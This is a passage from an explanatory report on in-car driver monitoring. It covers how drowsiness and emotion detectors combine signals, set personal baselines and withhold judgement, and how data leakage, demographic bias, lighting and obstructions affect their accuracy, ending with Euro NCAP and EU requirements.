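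The combined estimate is then 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 0.20, or 0.31. Real networks combine long lists of numbers this way, rather than two finished estimates, and training isn't guaranteed to produce sensible weights. *Cognitive-Causal Multi-Task Learning with Psychological State Conditioning for Assistive Driving Perception* (2026) uses attention to connect the view of the driver with the view of the road, which could help explain a startled face when the car ahead has just braked.

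Attention-based fusion did somewhat better than early fusion in the texting experiment by Valergaki and colleagues. In the test on simulated train drivers, adding body measurements to facial ones improved the result by only about three points. Extra signals help most when their errors are unrelated. PERCLOS and blink duration both depend on the same eyelid landmarks, so combining them helps little if the landmarks are wrong.

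### Face and skin conductance in 2021

In *DRER*, an early study of drivers, Oh, Ryu and colleagues (2021) reported a much larger gain from fusion. Thirteen people drove a simulator built around a Hyundai saloon. Before each drive, they watched a film chosen to produce one of eight states, such as anger, boredom or relief, and wrote about a similar experience of their own. They then drove for about five minutes while a camera recorded their faces and electrodes measured their skin conductance.

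One network estimated valence and arousal from the face, and another combined these with skin conductance to choose among the eight states. This is often called intermediate fusion because it combines extracted features rather than raw data or final decisions. With networks of the same size, accuracy was 41.1 percent from the face alone, 35.8 percent from skin conductance alone and 88.0 percent from both. The abstract gives the system's accuracy as 86.8 percent, while the results and conclusion give 88.6 percent for the best version.

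The test probably overestimates how well the system recognised emotion. Oh and colleagues cut the drives into about 310,000 samples of 0.1 seconds each and used a fifth of them for testing. They don't mention keeping any person or drive entirely out of the training data. If they divided the samples at random, almost every test sample had a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. Each participant drove once in each state, so a network that recognised the drive would also get the emotion right. Skin conductance changes slowly and could help identify a drive even if it revealed little about anger or boredom.

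A larger network raised accuracy by about three points with either signal alone, but by 22 points with both. We would expect this if the larger network was memorising combinations of values, although it could also have been learning a real relationship between the signals.

### Learning what is normal for one driver

People differ in how wide their eyes open, how often they blink and how fast their hearts beat. A personal baseline is a record of one driver's usual values. The software subtracts these values from later measurements or uses them to set thresholds.

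*Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* records the driver for five seconds before the trip, with eyes open and mouth closed, to get a baseline. It counts the eyes as closed when the eye aspect ratio falls below 75 percent of its baseline, and counts a yawn when the mouth aspect ratio rises above 140 percent of its baseline. A driver whose open eyes measure 0.40 gets a threshold of 0.30, while one whose open eyes measure 0.26 gets about 0.20. A fixed threshold of 0.27 would count the second driver's open eyes as closed.

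Personal thresholds raised the accuracy of classifying eyes as open or closed from 91.7 to 93.2 percent. The share of open eyes classified correctly rose from 89.0 to 98.9 percent, which should mean fewer false alarms. But the published totals imply that the share of closed eyes classified correctly fell from 95 to about 86 percent. In this test, personal thresholds seem to have reduced errors on open eyes by increasing errors on closed eyes, which are more dangerous.

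Other systems learn during the drive. *Adapting artificial neural networks to a specific driver enhances detection and prediction* (2018) trained a network on a group of simulator drivers and found that it performed poorly on a new driver. Adapting it with three minutes of that driver's data improved drowsiness detection by 40 percent.

A baseline is inaccurate if the driver is already drowsy when the software records it. Suppose the driver whose eyes normally measure 0.40 sets off with her lids drooping to 0.28. Her threshold becomes 0.21 instead of 0.30, so the software will count her eyes as open when they later droop to 0.25. *Journey tracker*, a 2024 system, uses the first ten minutes of a trip as its baseline, on the assumption that drivers are almost always alert then. It divides the ten minutes into ten-second segments and takes the highest count of closed-eye detections in any segment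 as the limit. One long doze in those ten minutes could raise the limit for the rest of the journey.

Dreißig and colleagues also treated the first ten minutes as the driver's alert state, and excluded drivers who started drowsy. That was reasonable for studying how drowsiness develops, but their results can't show how the method would work for someone who is already drowsy when they set off, such as a nurse driving home after a night shift.

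A similar problem arises if the driver is upset at the start. If an argument has raised her pulse from 68 to 84 beats a minute, the software will record 84 as normal. When a near miss later raises it to 86, the software will measure a rise of two beats instead of 18. As she calms down, it may classify her falling pulse as a sign of sleepiness.

Data from earlier trips reduce these risks. The algorithm by Oh and colleagues loads a driver's stored values if it has any, which requires the car to recognise who is driving. Software can also keep adjusting to the driver. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this with brain recordings. But if the baseline follows the driver too closely, the software may come to treat growing drowsiness as normal. A fixed limit for all drivers, such as two seconds with the eyes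 closed, protects against both errors.

### Steering, time of day and hours driven

A car already records its steering, and often its position in the lane. These signals are most useful when the driver is steering and the camera can't see her eyes. However, crosswinds or roadworks can make an alert driver's steering look erratic.

*Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) tested four methods that use only the movement of the vehicle. The best had an AUROC of 0.85. However, when the researchers reproduced published methods on open data, several gave results significantly different from those in the original papers.

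Time of day changes how likely a driver is to be drowsy before the camera has measured anything. Suppose that 1 in 100 drivers is drowsy at ten in the morning and 8 in 100 at four at night, and that drooping lids are six times as common among drowsy drivers as among alert ones. Multiplying the odds by six gives:

morning: (1 / 99) × 6 = 6 / 99, a probability of 6 percent

night: (8 / 92) × 6 = 48 / 92, a probability of 34 percent

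The time of day matters much less when the other evidence is strong. If a two-second closure is 500 times as common among drowsy drivers as among alert ones, the probabilities become 83 and 98 percent, and a warning makes sense at either hour. Time of day can also be misleading, because a night-shift worker may be sleepiest on the drive home at ten in the morning.

Hours driven are useful for a similar reason. *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* found that young drivers became sleepier during a monotonous drive, by their own ratings and objective measures. In *Detection and prediction of driver drowsiness using artificial neural network models*, Jacobé de Naurois, Bourdin and colleagues (2018) predicted when simulator drivers would reach a given level of drowsiness, with a reported error of about four minutes.

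Simulator experiments probably make elapsed time look more informative than it is on the road. If every participant starts rested and drives without a break, elapsed time alone will predict much of the increase in drowsiness. On real trips, drivers take breaks, swap seats or set off already exhausted.

### InCarEmo and video language models

A video language model produces a written answer to a written question about images. A carmaker could use one model to check whether a driver looks tired or is in some other state, without building a separate program for each. Yang and colleagues compared such models with smaller, specialised ones on InCarEmo, a collection of recordings they published in July 2026.

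The collection includes colour and infrared video of the 25 people acting in parked cars, with sound and the text of what they said. Each scene had a driver and a passenger. The language model GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 dialogues on subjects such as traffic and trip planning, a language model assigned emotions to the lines, and trained reviewers checked both. The participants rehearsed before filming. The collection has 3,600 clips for emotion, which average 7.5 seconds, as well as 230 for fatigue and 270 for distraction.

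Three experts independently labelled each clip as neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised or anxious, or with a state such as fatigue. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the participants had to re-record clips in which the expression didn't match the intended emotion, so ambiguous performances were less likely to remain in the dataset.

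| Model | Trained on InCarEmo | Emotion accuracy | Fatigue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised small models | Yes | 82.3% | 84.6% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Yes | 74.7% | Not reported |
| AffectGPT | Yes | 73.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 55.8% | 66.1% |

The small emotion model has about 0.9 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in Emotion-LLaMA. The small model's lead over GPT-4o partly reflects training on the same kind of acting. Its lead of about eight points over Emotion-LLaMA is a fairer comparison, because training also raised Emotion-LLaMA's score, from 46.5 to 74.7 percent. GPT-4o had a different advantage on emotion, because its input included dialogue it had written. With video alone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 57.6 percent.

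The fatigue result supports using explicit measurements, since the small model used eye and mouth ratios and PERCLOS. The percentages are less precise than they look, because Yang and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the data for testing, which for fatigue is about 23 clips from two or three people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

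InCarEmo gives clearer evidence for combining signals. The small model's accuracy on emotion was 71.0 percent with video alone, 73.8 percent with voice alone and 81.1 percent with both. Adding the spoken words raised it only to 82.3 percent. A driver who is alone and silent would not provide voice or words.

Training also helps video language models describe drivers' actions. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that three models could not reliably describe fine details of what drivers were doing. A model trained on detailed descriptions scored 76 on a separate collection of recordings, compared with 66 for a model without that training.

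### Calibrated confidence and "unknown"

Neural networks often assign probabilities that are too high to their estimates, so developers calibrate them by adjusting the probabilities to match how often the estimates are right on recordings kept out of training.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 3 for "drowsy" and 0 for "alert" give a 95 percent probability of drowsiness without the correction. With *T* = 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 82 percent, but the most likely label stays the same.

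Calibrated probabilities let the software answer "unknown" when either label would be too risky. Suppose the penalty is 20 points for calling a drowsy driver alert, 4 for calling an alert driver drowsy, and 1 for answering "unknown". "Alert" has a lower expected penalty than "unknown" only if the probability of drowsiness is below 1 in 20, or 5 percent. "Drowsy" does only if the probability of alertness is below 1 in 4, which means the probability of drowsiness is above 75 percent. Between 5 and 75 percent, "unknown" has the lowest expected penalty.

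"Unknown" is also the safest answer when something such as a scarf covers most of the driver's face.

### Withholding judgement according to risk

Qiu and colleagues tested this approach in June 2026 on simulator recordings from the manD dataset. Their software used video, heart rate and skin conductance to label the demand on the driver as high or low. A fast network made each estimate in about 3 milliseconds. A second program, the gate, then estimated whether the fast network was right, using that network's confidence, the quality of the bodily signals and whether the video-only estimate disagreed with the combined one.

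The system accepted the estimate if its predicted reliability met the gate's threshold. Otherwise, it could give no estimate or query a large vision-language model. Qiu and colleagues chose the threshold by assigning a penalty to each outcome, with the largest for labelling high demand as low.

| Result | Fast network alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases given a label | 100% | 84.4% |
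| High demand labelled low | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| High demand, judgement withheld | 0% | 12.7% |
| High demand, mislabelled or withheld | 17.4% | 18.0% |

The gate cut the most dangerous error by more than two-thirds, mainly by changing wrong answers to "unknown". The share of high-demand cases that the system failed to identify therefore hardly changed, and the benefit depends on how the car responds to an "unknown" result.

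The gate left fewer high-demand cases labelled low than two simpler ways of withholding the same share of judgements. Withholding at random left 14.7 percent of high-demand cases labelled low, and withholding the judgements with the lowest confidence left 10.3 percent. The large model contributed little. It took 8.6 seconds per case and was less accurate than the fast network, and the gate never used it in three of the four runs.

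The bodily signals helped too, raising balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for high and low demand) from 74.6 to 91.0 percent. But a program given only the driver's scenario reached 90.9 percent. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe the task as recognising demand created by a scenario rather than measuring stress. High demand also made up about 89 percent of the test cases in one published breakdown, far more than in an ordinary commute.

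In a separate comparison, forecasting the fast network's mistakes a few steps ahead reduced the share of high-demand cases labelled low from 7.2 to 5.1 percent, but the share mislabelled or withheld rose from 11.0 to 11.4 percent.

Calibration was the main unsolved problem. The fast network's confidence was reasonably accurate on average but much less accurate for some people in some scenarios, such as one participant in the anger scenario and another in the fear scenario. Thresholds that met a chosen level of risk on one set of recordings did not meet it on another. Setting a separate threshold for each scenario did not help and increased the share of high-demand cases that the system labelled low-demand.

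## Accuracy across drivers, roads and lighting

A published accuracy figure describes how software performed on one set of recordings. It predicts performance for a new driver only if the software had not been trained on the people in the test, those people were actually in the state they were labeled with, and the lighting was similar to that in an ordinary car. Many tests with scores above 90 percent did not meet at least one of these conditions.

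### Recognising the person instead of the state

A network can label videos in UTA-RLDD, a widely used drowsiness collection, correctly without detecting drowsiness. *A Realistic Dataset and Baseline Temporal Model for Early Drowsiness Detection* (2019) describes how 60 students and university staff filmed themselves with a phone or web camera, once while alert, once at low vigilance and once while drowsy. Every frame of a video therefore has the same label. If a man made his drowsy video by lamplight in a grey hoodie, a network can label it correctly by recognising the lamp and the hoodie. Wolter and colleagues noticed that resolution, frame rate and lighting varied between people but stayed consistent for each person, so a network can also use these to tell people apart.

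These clues help only if the same videos supply both the training and the test images. Data leakage means that information from the test data gets into the training, and a random split of video frames almost guarantees it. Suppose a study samples 750 frames from each ten-minute video, so that neighbouring frames are 0.8 seconds apart, and puts a random 80 percent of them into the training set. A test frame has no immediate neighbour in the training set only if both its neighbours are also in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. For the other 96 percent of test frames, the training set contains a nearly identical frame with the same label.

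In 2021, Tamanani and colleagues reported 91.8 percent accuracy on UTA-RLDD. Caballero García-Alcaide, Sesmero and colleagues, in *Analyzing Model Behavior for Driver Emotion Recognition and Drowsiness Detection*, attribute that figure to the data not being split by person, a step that keeps people in the training data out of the test data. Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-based Analysis of Driver Activity and Driving Performance*, tested the same type of network with and without such a split on the alert and drowsy videos. It scored 99.7 percent on new images of people it had trained on and 67.8 percent on people it had never seen. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so splitting by person removed nearly two-thirds of the network's apparent advantage over guessing.

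The same researchers found an even larger drop when they estimated alcohol levels from thermal images of four people in a driving simulator. A network trained on all four people chose the right one of five alcohol ranges 98.7 percent of the time. When it was trained on one person and tested on another, its accuracy was 16 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Training on three people and testing on the fourth gave 92.6 percent. Greer and colleagues take this as a sign that more training data helps, which is likely, but each result for a new person depends on a single test person.

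Leakage is common in other fields too. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. Leakage is easy to miss because the only sign of it is suspiciously good results. It also occurs in industry. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an engineer described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70 percent for training and 30 percent for validation. Several others gave similar accounts, but the design and verification staff said they had never come across leakage in their work.

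*A Facial-Expression-Aware Edge AI System for Driver Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports 98.6 percent accuracy in sorting faces into fear, distraction, drowsiness and neutral. The developers combined video frames with photographs from other collections, then used 80 percent of the images for training and 20 percent for testing. Unless they kept each person's images in only one of those two sets, the score has the same weakness as the 91.8 percent figure. They defined drowsiness as closed or half-closed eyes, and fear as a wide-open mouth and eyes, so even a perfect score would show only that the network recognises those poses.

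### Results on new people

A subject-independent test evaluates a system only on people whose recordings were not used to train it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Driver Behavior Analysis Approaches* recommends leaving out several drivers at a time, because a monitoring system in a real car will be used on drivers who were not in its training data. The system could be adapted to the owner's face, but recordings of the owner reliably labelled as drowsy would rarely be available.

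Caballero García-Alcaide and colleagues trained 12 networks on 48 people from UTA-RLDD, used six more to check progress, and tested on the remaining six. Most of the networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy on the training images, but they scored between 49 and 72 percent on the test people. The scores depended heavily on which six people were in the group. One network scored 75 percent on the six used to check progress and 49 percent on the test six.

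The network with the highest test score, 72 percent, was a poor drowsiness detector. It mislabelled fewer than 7 percent of the alert images as drowsy, but only because it labelled more than 70 percent of all images "awake". Half the test images showed drowsy people, so these figures imply that it missed about half of them. The researchers preferred a simpler network that scored 68 percent and made both kinds of error about equally often, with false alarms on 32 percent of the alert images. They looked at the test results when choosing it, so even 68 percent may be slightly too high.

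Both studies used single images, which can't show whether an eye is blinking or closing slowly. Greer and colleagues show an alert person in mid-blink whom their network labelled drowsy. Software that tracks the eyelids over a minute should do better than 68 percent, but these tests can't show how much better it would do for new people.

### Acted drowsiness and simulated driving

Some scores above 90 percent come from tests on people who were not in the training data. *Long-term Multi-granularity Deep Framework for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2018) reports 90.05 percent on NTHU-DDD, a dataset from Taiwan, after training on 18 volunteers and testing on four others. But the volunteers were acting. According to *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (2025), they sat on a chair and played a simple driving game while researchers guided them through yawning,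 slow blinking, falling asleep and bursting into laughter.

Researchers have good reason to use actors. *Drivers Drowsiness Detection using Condition-Adaptive Representation Learning Framework* (2019) describes collecting drowsiness data in real driving as too difficult and dangerous. But actors show the signs they were asked to show, usually clearly and all together, so testing on them can't measure how often a sleepy driver shows none of those signs and, for example, stares ahead with open eyes. The people in UTA-RLDD judged themselves to be drowsy and weren't told which signs to show, which may partly explain why networks are less accurate on their videos. However, they were reading, watching something or sitting idle, not driving.

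Researchers can safely study real sleepiness in simulators, but the results can overestimate accuracy on real roads, where both PERCLOS and camera estimates of pulse were less dependable. Simulators leave out much of what disturbs a camera, including vibration, sun and frequent glances over the shoulder. They also remove the danger that may keep a tired driver's eyes open.

### Results on a different collection

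People in one dataset usually share a camera, a room and a set of instructions, so a network can rely on these even when it is tested on new people. It can't do so when tested on a different dataset. In *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) trained networks separately on three datasets: NTHU-DDD, DROZY (14 people with sensors attached to their faces) and CEW (photographs from the web of about 2,400 people with open or closed eyes). The networks scored between 85 and 99 percent on held-out images from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on 30,348 images from online videos of South African faces. The networks trained on NTHU-DDD and DROZY fell to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, while those trained on CEW lost little accuracy.

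| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UTA-RLDD (Greer and colleagues) | New images of the same people | 99.7% |
| UTA-RLDD (Greer and colleagues) | New people | 67.8% |
| UTA-RLDD (Caballero García-Alcaide and colleagues) | New people | 49–72% |
| NTHU-DDD, acted (*Long-term Multi-granularity Deep Framework*) | New people, also acting | 90.1% |
| NTHU-DDD or DROZY (Ngxande and colleagues) | South African faces from online videos | About 50% |

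The number of people in each collection may explain much of the difference between the three. NTHU-DDD and DROZY supplied thousands of images but showed only a few people, while CEW included thousands of people, with a few images of each. CEW was also more similar to the test set because both came from the internet.

*A Semi-Supervised Neural Framework for Real-Time Drowsiness Detection Using Facial Cues* (January 2026) reports an even higher score on NTHU-DDD, 99.99 percent, and 95.94 percent on UTA-RLDD. The UTA-RLDD figure may not be comparable with 68 percent if the same people were in the training and test data.

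### Class imbalance

Researchers usually test on roughly equal numbers of alert and drowsy images, although alert driving is far more common on the road. In NTHU-DDD, for example, 54 percent of the images are labeled "drowsy".

Suppose only 2 percent of images from ordinary driving show a drowsy person. The network that scored 72 percent by labeling most images "awake" would then score about 92 percent, although it would still miss half the drowsy images. The more balanced network would still score 68 percent, but of every 1,000 images it would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 314, so only 4 percent of its alerts would be right. Accuracy can therefore exceed 90 percent simply because most of the images show awake people.

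Imbalanced data also distorts training. Caballero García-Alcaide and colleagues trained networks to recognise emotion using FER-2013, a collection of 35,887 small photographs in which 25 percent of the faces are happy and 2 percent are disgusted. Two of their 12 networks each had an accuracy of 24.7 percent, which matches the share of happy faces, so they had very probably learned to label every face happy. The best network was 66.3 percent accurate overall, but it recognised 86 percent of happy faces and only 60 percent of disgusted ones.

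### Narrow eyes

Many systems count an eye as closed when the eye aspect ratio, its height divided by its width, falls below a fixed threshold. Eyes differ in height even when people are fully awake. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the rules by which an independent European organisation rates the safety of new cars, uses a range of 6 to 12 mm. For two eyes that are both 30 mm wide, the ratios are:

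narrow eye: 6 / 30 = 0.20

wide eye: 12 / 30 = 0.40

With a threshold of 0.25, the software classifies the first driver's eyes as closed whenever she looks normally at the road, so her PERCLOS would approach 100 percent. The second driver's eye opening would have to narrow from 12 mm to 7.5 mm before the software counted her eyes as closed. A lower threshold of 0.15 would stop the false alarms for the first driver, but the second driver's eyes could be 60 percent closed and still count as open.

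A threshold based on each driver's usual eye opening avoids this conflict, and *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning Systems* (2026) describes a system that learns one. Such a threshold doesn't solve the problem of low image resolution. If each pixel covers a millimetre, a narrow eye is only six pixels high when open. Landmark errors of three pixels are ordinary for an eye of this size, and they equal half the distance between open and shut.

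Drivers in China have reported false alarms of this kind since at least 2022. That July, the OECD's *AI Driver Monitoring Systems Misclassify Drivers with Small Eyes as Drowsy* (2022) recorded complaints from owners of Xpeng and other cars whose assisted-driving systems had penalised them. Carscoops' *Some cars driver monitoring systems think Chinese drivers are asleep* (2022) describes one owner who posted a screenshot of the points his Xpeng had deducted and asked whether people with small eyes didn't deserve to use its driving assistant. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* reports that Chang Yan, a car blogger, had the same trouble with his Nio and with cars from General Motors and Voyah, and that the Voyah blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake.

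In a later case, the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 received about 20 fatigue warnings on a short trip. Oddity Central's *Chinese Man with Small Eyes Keeps Triggering Car’s ‘Asleep at the Wheel’* reports that the warnings stopped when he opened his eyes wide and returned when he relaxed them, as expected with a fixed threshold for eye opening. MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* reports that Xiaomi's customer service called this a normal response and said he could switch the alert off, but advised against it. Switching it off removes the alert's protection altogether.

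These reports don't show how common the problem is, because nobody counted the people with narrow eyes who received no false alarms. An engineer at one carmaker told Yicai Global that the systems probably fail to recognise some types of face. A lack of East Asian faces in the training data could be one reason, though this seems less likely for Xpeng, Nio and Xiaomi, which are Chinese companies selling mainly to Chinese drivers. A single threshold for eye opening would fail for some people in any population, because eye openings vary from person to person.

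### Skin tone and ethnicity

Ngxande and colleagues trained networks mostly on light-skinned faces and tested them on a set that included many dark-skinned ones. The fall to 50 percent doesn't measure the effect of skin tone, because so much else changed too. Their better evidence comes from the networks that were trained on CEW and did well overall. The researchers arranged the South African faces in a grid with similar faces close together, then coloured each face by the size of the error. The errors clustered among the darker faces. The method doesn't require anyone to assign people to racial groups, but it also gives no error rate for each group.

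In a follow-up, *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), networks trained on the same three collections scored between 52 and 61 percent on a more varied set that included African faces. The researchers then generated artificial faces and added those that most resembled the faces the network got wrong. After seven rounds, accuracy on separate test images reached 92 percent. Adding faces at random helped less. The generator needed some real faces from each group to imitate, so the technique can only rebalance groups already in the collection.

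The most detailed figures come from *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, a November 2026 audit from ALFIE, a European research project on ethical AI. The company Catalink tested six drowsiness models, five of them publicly available, on both whole camera frames and cropped faces, for a total of 12 configurations. It used about 2,000 images from three public driving datasets, half alert and half drowsy. Five annotators recorded each person's perceived ethnicity and gender, and any glasses or facial hair.

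| Characteristic | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Gaps of 27 to 42 F1 points between best- and worst-served groups, in all 12 configurations |
| Gender | Better for men in 7 of 12 |
| Glasses | Worse for people with glasses in 9 of 12 |
| Facial hair | Better for people with facial hair in 9 of 12 |

African and Middle Eastern drivers most often had the worst results. The Middle Eastern group was one of the largest in the test, so a shortage of test images doesn't explain its result. The gap between the best and worst of six groups will always be larger than a typical gap between two, and some of it may come from differences between the datasets if certain groups came mainly from one dataset. Even so, 27 points is a very large gap for a safety device.

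One model missed 31 percent of drowsy women and 15 percent of drowsy men, a difference that was not visible in its overall accuracy. Two other models were close to guessing for everybody, which is the only reason they looked the fairest when all the gaps between groups were averaged.

Neither the audit nor the South African test covers the cameras and software in production cars. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, so light and dark faces should look more alike in a production camera's near-infrared images. That may remove one cause of the gap, but it won't fix errors from training a network on too few faces of a certain shape. Researchers also know little about what causes such errors. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) found that most studies used people of one ethnicity and that many didn't report it. A system needs gaze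 software to tell a lowered glance from a closing eye. According to *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), no earlier work had examined such software for bias, partly because its datasets have no demographic labels.

### Age, facial hair and culture

The 60 people in UTA-RLDD had an average age of 25, and 51 of them were men. The published ethnic breakdown covers all 60 and includes no Black participants. *In-vehicle alertness monitoring for older adults* nevertheless used this dataset to train and test a monitor for older drivers. The monitor's accuracy in that test is therefore little evidence of how well it would work for people in their seventies, whose upper eyelids often hang lower and whose skin folds may hide the edge of the lid. Measuring their eyelids more accurately might not be enough either, because the older drivers on the test track didn't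 close their eyes more after a sleepless night.

The Catalink audit's facial hair result is odd, because a beard hides part of the face and should make yawns harder to see. The company suspects shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that happens to match the label in its training data. For example, if the bearded men in that data appear mostly in drowsy recordings, the network may treat a beard as a sign of drowsiness. It would then detect more drowsy bearded drivers but also raise more false alarms for alert ones.

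Culture affects emotion detection more than drowsiness detection, because a detector tuned to strong expressions will miss more emotions in groups that show them less strongly. How many more is unknown, because developers of driver-emotion software seem not to have published error rates by culture. A test within one region, such as the one on 27 drivers from the Ecuadorian highlands, can't show how error rates differ between cultures.

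### Night, low sun and flicker

Near-infrared cameras are most useful in the dark, because they supply their own light. In *Attention-Based Multi-Modal Multi-View Fusion Approach for Driver Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen, Dey and colleagues (2024) combined near-infrared, colour and depth images from two cameras in a vehicle. They report over 95 percent accuracy in recognising the expressions of 16 people, by day and by night and with the head in four positions. The participants posed the expressions, so this is evidence that the method works in poor light, but not that it detects what a driver feels.

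An ordinary colour camera has more trouble in poor light. In the train-driver experiment by Nocentini and colleagues, accuracy at separating "alert" from "not alert" fell from 99 percent with the room lights on to 94 percent with them off, even though people acted "not alert" simply by keeping their eyes closed. Recognition of the harder emergency state fell from 56 to 51 percent. The researchers blame both the camera and the landmark software, which was trained mainly on well-lit images.

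Sunlight contains near-infrared, so it can affect near-infrared images of the driver. Chen and colleagues write that ambient light doesn't affect these images, which is fair for night driving but too strong for a sunny day. A low sun from the side can overexpose one half of the face and leave the other in shadow. Short flashes and exposures reduce this effect, as does a filter that admits only the wavelength of the camera's lamps, but they don't stop the driver from squinting.

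Euro NCAP expects a system to work in light from 1 lux (a dark night) to 100,000 lux (full daylight). An image with 256 levels of brightness can't cover that 100,000-fold range in one exposure, so the camera has to keep adjusting its exposure and may lose a few frames each time the light changes suddenly.

Those changes are frequent in flickering light. When a car passes trees 10 metres apart at 50 km/h, each patch of sun or shade lasts about 0.36 seconds, as long as a slow blink. If the software loses the eyelids in every bright patch and counts the lost frames as closed, it will record a long series of false blinks. The train-driver experiment is a poor test of this because its lights switched only every 15 seconds, which is more like driving through an occasional tunnel than past a row of trees.

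### Glasses, masks, hats and hands

Glasses are the most common obstruction. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* reports that 37 percent of Australians wear prescription glasses full-time, and cites several studies that found lower accuracy for people with glasses. The frame can cross the line of the eyelid, and the lens can reflect the camera's lamps as bright spots over the eye. Near-infrared lighting does not reduce these reflections and may cause them.

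Whether a camera can see a driver's eyes through sunglasses depends on how much light the lenses let through at the camera's wavelength. Some lenses that look black are nearly clear in near-infrared, so a near-infrared camera can see the eyes behind them. Light from the camera's lamps passes through the lens twice, on the way to the eye and on the way back, so a lens that transmits 70 percent of the light returns 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). A lens that transmits 15 percent returns about 2 percent, too little to be sure of a good image.

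A face mask leaves the eyelids visible but hides yawns and most of the facial movements that distinguish frustration from a neutral face. A cap or a long fringe hides the eyelids but leaves the lower face visible. A hand at the top of the steering wheel can completely block a camera on the steering column, even when the driver is sitting normally. In each case the landmark software may still produce points for the hidden features, so the system also has to detect that they are hidden.

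### Euro NCAP's list of drivers and conditions

Euro NCAP lists many of these difficulties. To earn points for driver monitoring, a carmaker has to show in a dossier that its system works across the full range of each item. Version 1.2 of the protocol, from July 2026, sets three levels of requirement.

| Driver, condition or behaviour | Range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 | Must work |
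| Sex | Male and female | Must work |
| Height | Small woman to large man (5th to 95th percentile) | Must work |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6, from palest to darkest | Must work |
| Eyelid opening | 6 to 12 mm | Must work |
| Light | 1 to 100,000 lux | Must work |
| Clear glasses | Over 70 percent transmittance, including thick rims | Must work |
| Facial hair | Under 20 mm and over 150 mm | Must work |
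| Face mask | Worn over the nose and mouth | Must work |
| Talking | – | Must work |
| Dark sunglasses | Under 15 percent transmittance | Notice if not working |
| One hand on the wheel | At 12 o'clock | Notice if not working |
| Hat or cap | – | Notice if not working |
| Long fringe | Covering the eyes | Notice if not working |
| Eyelash make-up | Thick | Notice if not working |
| Eating, laughing, singing, smoking or vaping, sneezing | – | Exempt |
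| Rubbing or scratching the eyes | – | Exempt |

Where a notice is enough, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped. It may sound the message only once per journey, but it must keep a visual message on display or repeat it every ten minutes. This is a sensible compromise when a cap or a hand blocks the camera's view, because the driver can move either, but it is less satisfactory for someone who needs to drive in dark glasses all afternoon.

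The list addresses the Chinese drivers' complaints by requiring systems to work with eyes that open 6 mm. It also defines sunglasses by how much light they transmit at the camera's wavelength, but it leaves out lenses that transmit between 15 and 70 percent. Each difficulty is listed separately, although a driver may have narrow eyes, thick glasses and the sun in her face at the same time. The list doesn't cover differences in how people express emotion.

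Budzan and Wyżgolik report in *Emotion-Aware Contextual Modelling for Robust Driver Fatigue Detection* that speaking and smiling both cause false positives in the eye aspect ratio and PERCLOS. Euro NCAP requires a system to cope with speech but exempts laughter, which narrows the eyes even more. Carmakers must describe whether and how each behaviour on Euro NCAP's list affects the monitoring.

Apart from singing, most of the exempt behaviours are brief, so a system loses little by ignoring them. Rubbing the eyes is the most awkward exemption because drivers often do it when fighting sleep, and the hand hides the eyelids when their movement would be most informative.

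## What regulators and safety raters require

EU law sets minimum requirements for new cars, and Euro NCAP awards points to cars that exceed them. Both cover drowsiness and distraction, but not stress or anger. A separate EU law, the AI Act, restricts software designed to detect those states.

### The EU drowsiness warning

The EU has required a drowsiness warning in new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 2022, and in all new vehicles of these kinds since July 2024. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) requires the system to warn the driver at sleepiness equivalent to 8 on the KSS and allows it to warn at 7.

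The system must switch on above 70 km/h and begin monitoring within five minutes. It must work day and night, but carmakers need to show this only for multi-lane roads with visible markings on both sides of the lane. Drivers can silence the warnings but can't turn off the monitoring, and the warnings normally return the next time the car starts.

The rule requires the system to rely mainly on signals from the vehicle, and the Commission recommends steering or lane position. Drowsy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and they wander more within the lane. A carmaker may use a different measure of driving if it is accurate and robust, and may add physiological measures as a secondary source.

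The distraction rule influenced the hardware more than the drowsiness rule did, because carmakers can meet the drowsiness rule without a cabin camera. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, describes cabin cameras and sensors as critical to meeting the distraction rule.

### How carmakers test the warning

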